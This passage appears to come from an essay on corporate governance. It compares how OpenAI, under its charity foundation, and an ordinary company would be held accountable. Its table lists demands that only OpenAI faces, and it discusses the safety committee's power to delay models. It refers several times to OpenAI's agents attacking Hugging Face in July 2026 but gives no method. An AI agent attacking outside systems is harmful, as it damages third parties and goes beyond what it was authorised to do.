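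Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of structure, because they differ in age, leadership and products as well as legal form. Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self avoids some of these problems, but the cost of building AI rose enormously over the same years, so OpenAI might have become more commercial after 2019 even without changing its structure.

How often each company puts money first also matters. Suppose an ordinary company releases every risky product that would make money, and a company under a charity releases eight out of ten. Both usually favour profit, but the second has kept two risky products off the market. The chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified that it had asked for two models to be delayed, and the public would probably never have learned this without Musk's lawsuit. Outsiders see the products a company releases much more easily than the ones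 it holds back, so studies of public conduct will tend to miss cases where a mission made a difference.

Lévesque's finding is therefore good evidence that an unusual structure doesn't guarantee unusual conduct, but weaker evidence that structure has no effect. It also concerns conduct, not accountability. A company that must explain itself to a regulator can still put profit first, especially if the penalties are small.

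### An ordinary company with the same record

The hypothetical ordinary company again has OpenAI's products, users and valuation, but no charity has ever controlled it. In this scenario, it has made the same claims about testing as OpenAI, and its agents attack Hugging Face in July 2026.

This company could face all four rounds of questions on the same legal grounds. SB 53 would apply to it, and so would the White House commitments if it signed them. California and Florida could bring the same suits against it that they have brought against OpenAI. The demands below are the main ones it would not face.

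| Demand that only OpenAI would face | Who could make it | Known use after the Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the Foundation's directors are pursuing the mission | An attorney general, under charity law | None confirmed, though the basis of Delaware's subpoena is unclear |
| Show that OpenAI has kept its commitments of October 2025 | California and Delaware | No public enforcement |
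| Justify a model's release to a charity's committee | The Safety and Security Committee | The committee was to oversee OpenAI's investigation |
| Show that the charity received a fair price and that insiders did not misuse its assets | An attorney general, and sometimes other people connected to the charity | None known in response to the attack |
| Explain what happened to charitable donations | An attorney general, and sometimes a donor | None known; Musk had already lost |
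| Show the charity's tax returns | Anyone | Little relevance to safety |

Some demands on OpenAI, such as a large shareholder's lawsuit over the balance between profit and public benefit, don't belong on this list because Anthropic would face them too.

Most of the demands that are unique to OpenAI concern the charity's money and purpose. The most useful one for safety is probably the committee's, because the committee can stop a model before anyone gets hurt, while the states' consumer lawsuits usually come after something has gone wrong. An ordinary company could set up a similar committee, but its board could overrule or abolish it without notifying an attorney general. OpenAI's committee is not fully independent of the company either.

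Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI's structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers", according to the abstract on LexBlog. The Hugging Face attack may be an example, because OpenAI has to notify California before it changes its control or mission, but not before it runs a dangerous experiment on an unreleased model.

If the attack badly damaged the imaginary company's business, its shareholders could replace the board, unless a founder controlled the votes as Zuckerberg does at Meta. OpenAI's investors can't, because the Foundation chooses the directors.

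This comparison assumes that the two companies would have behaved the same way until July 2026, which is far from certain. An ordinary company might have released the models that OpenAI's committee delayed, and had an accident sooner. It might also have gone public years earlier, and its lawyers and insurers might have insisted on stricter testing.
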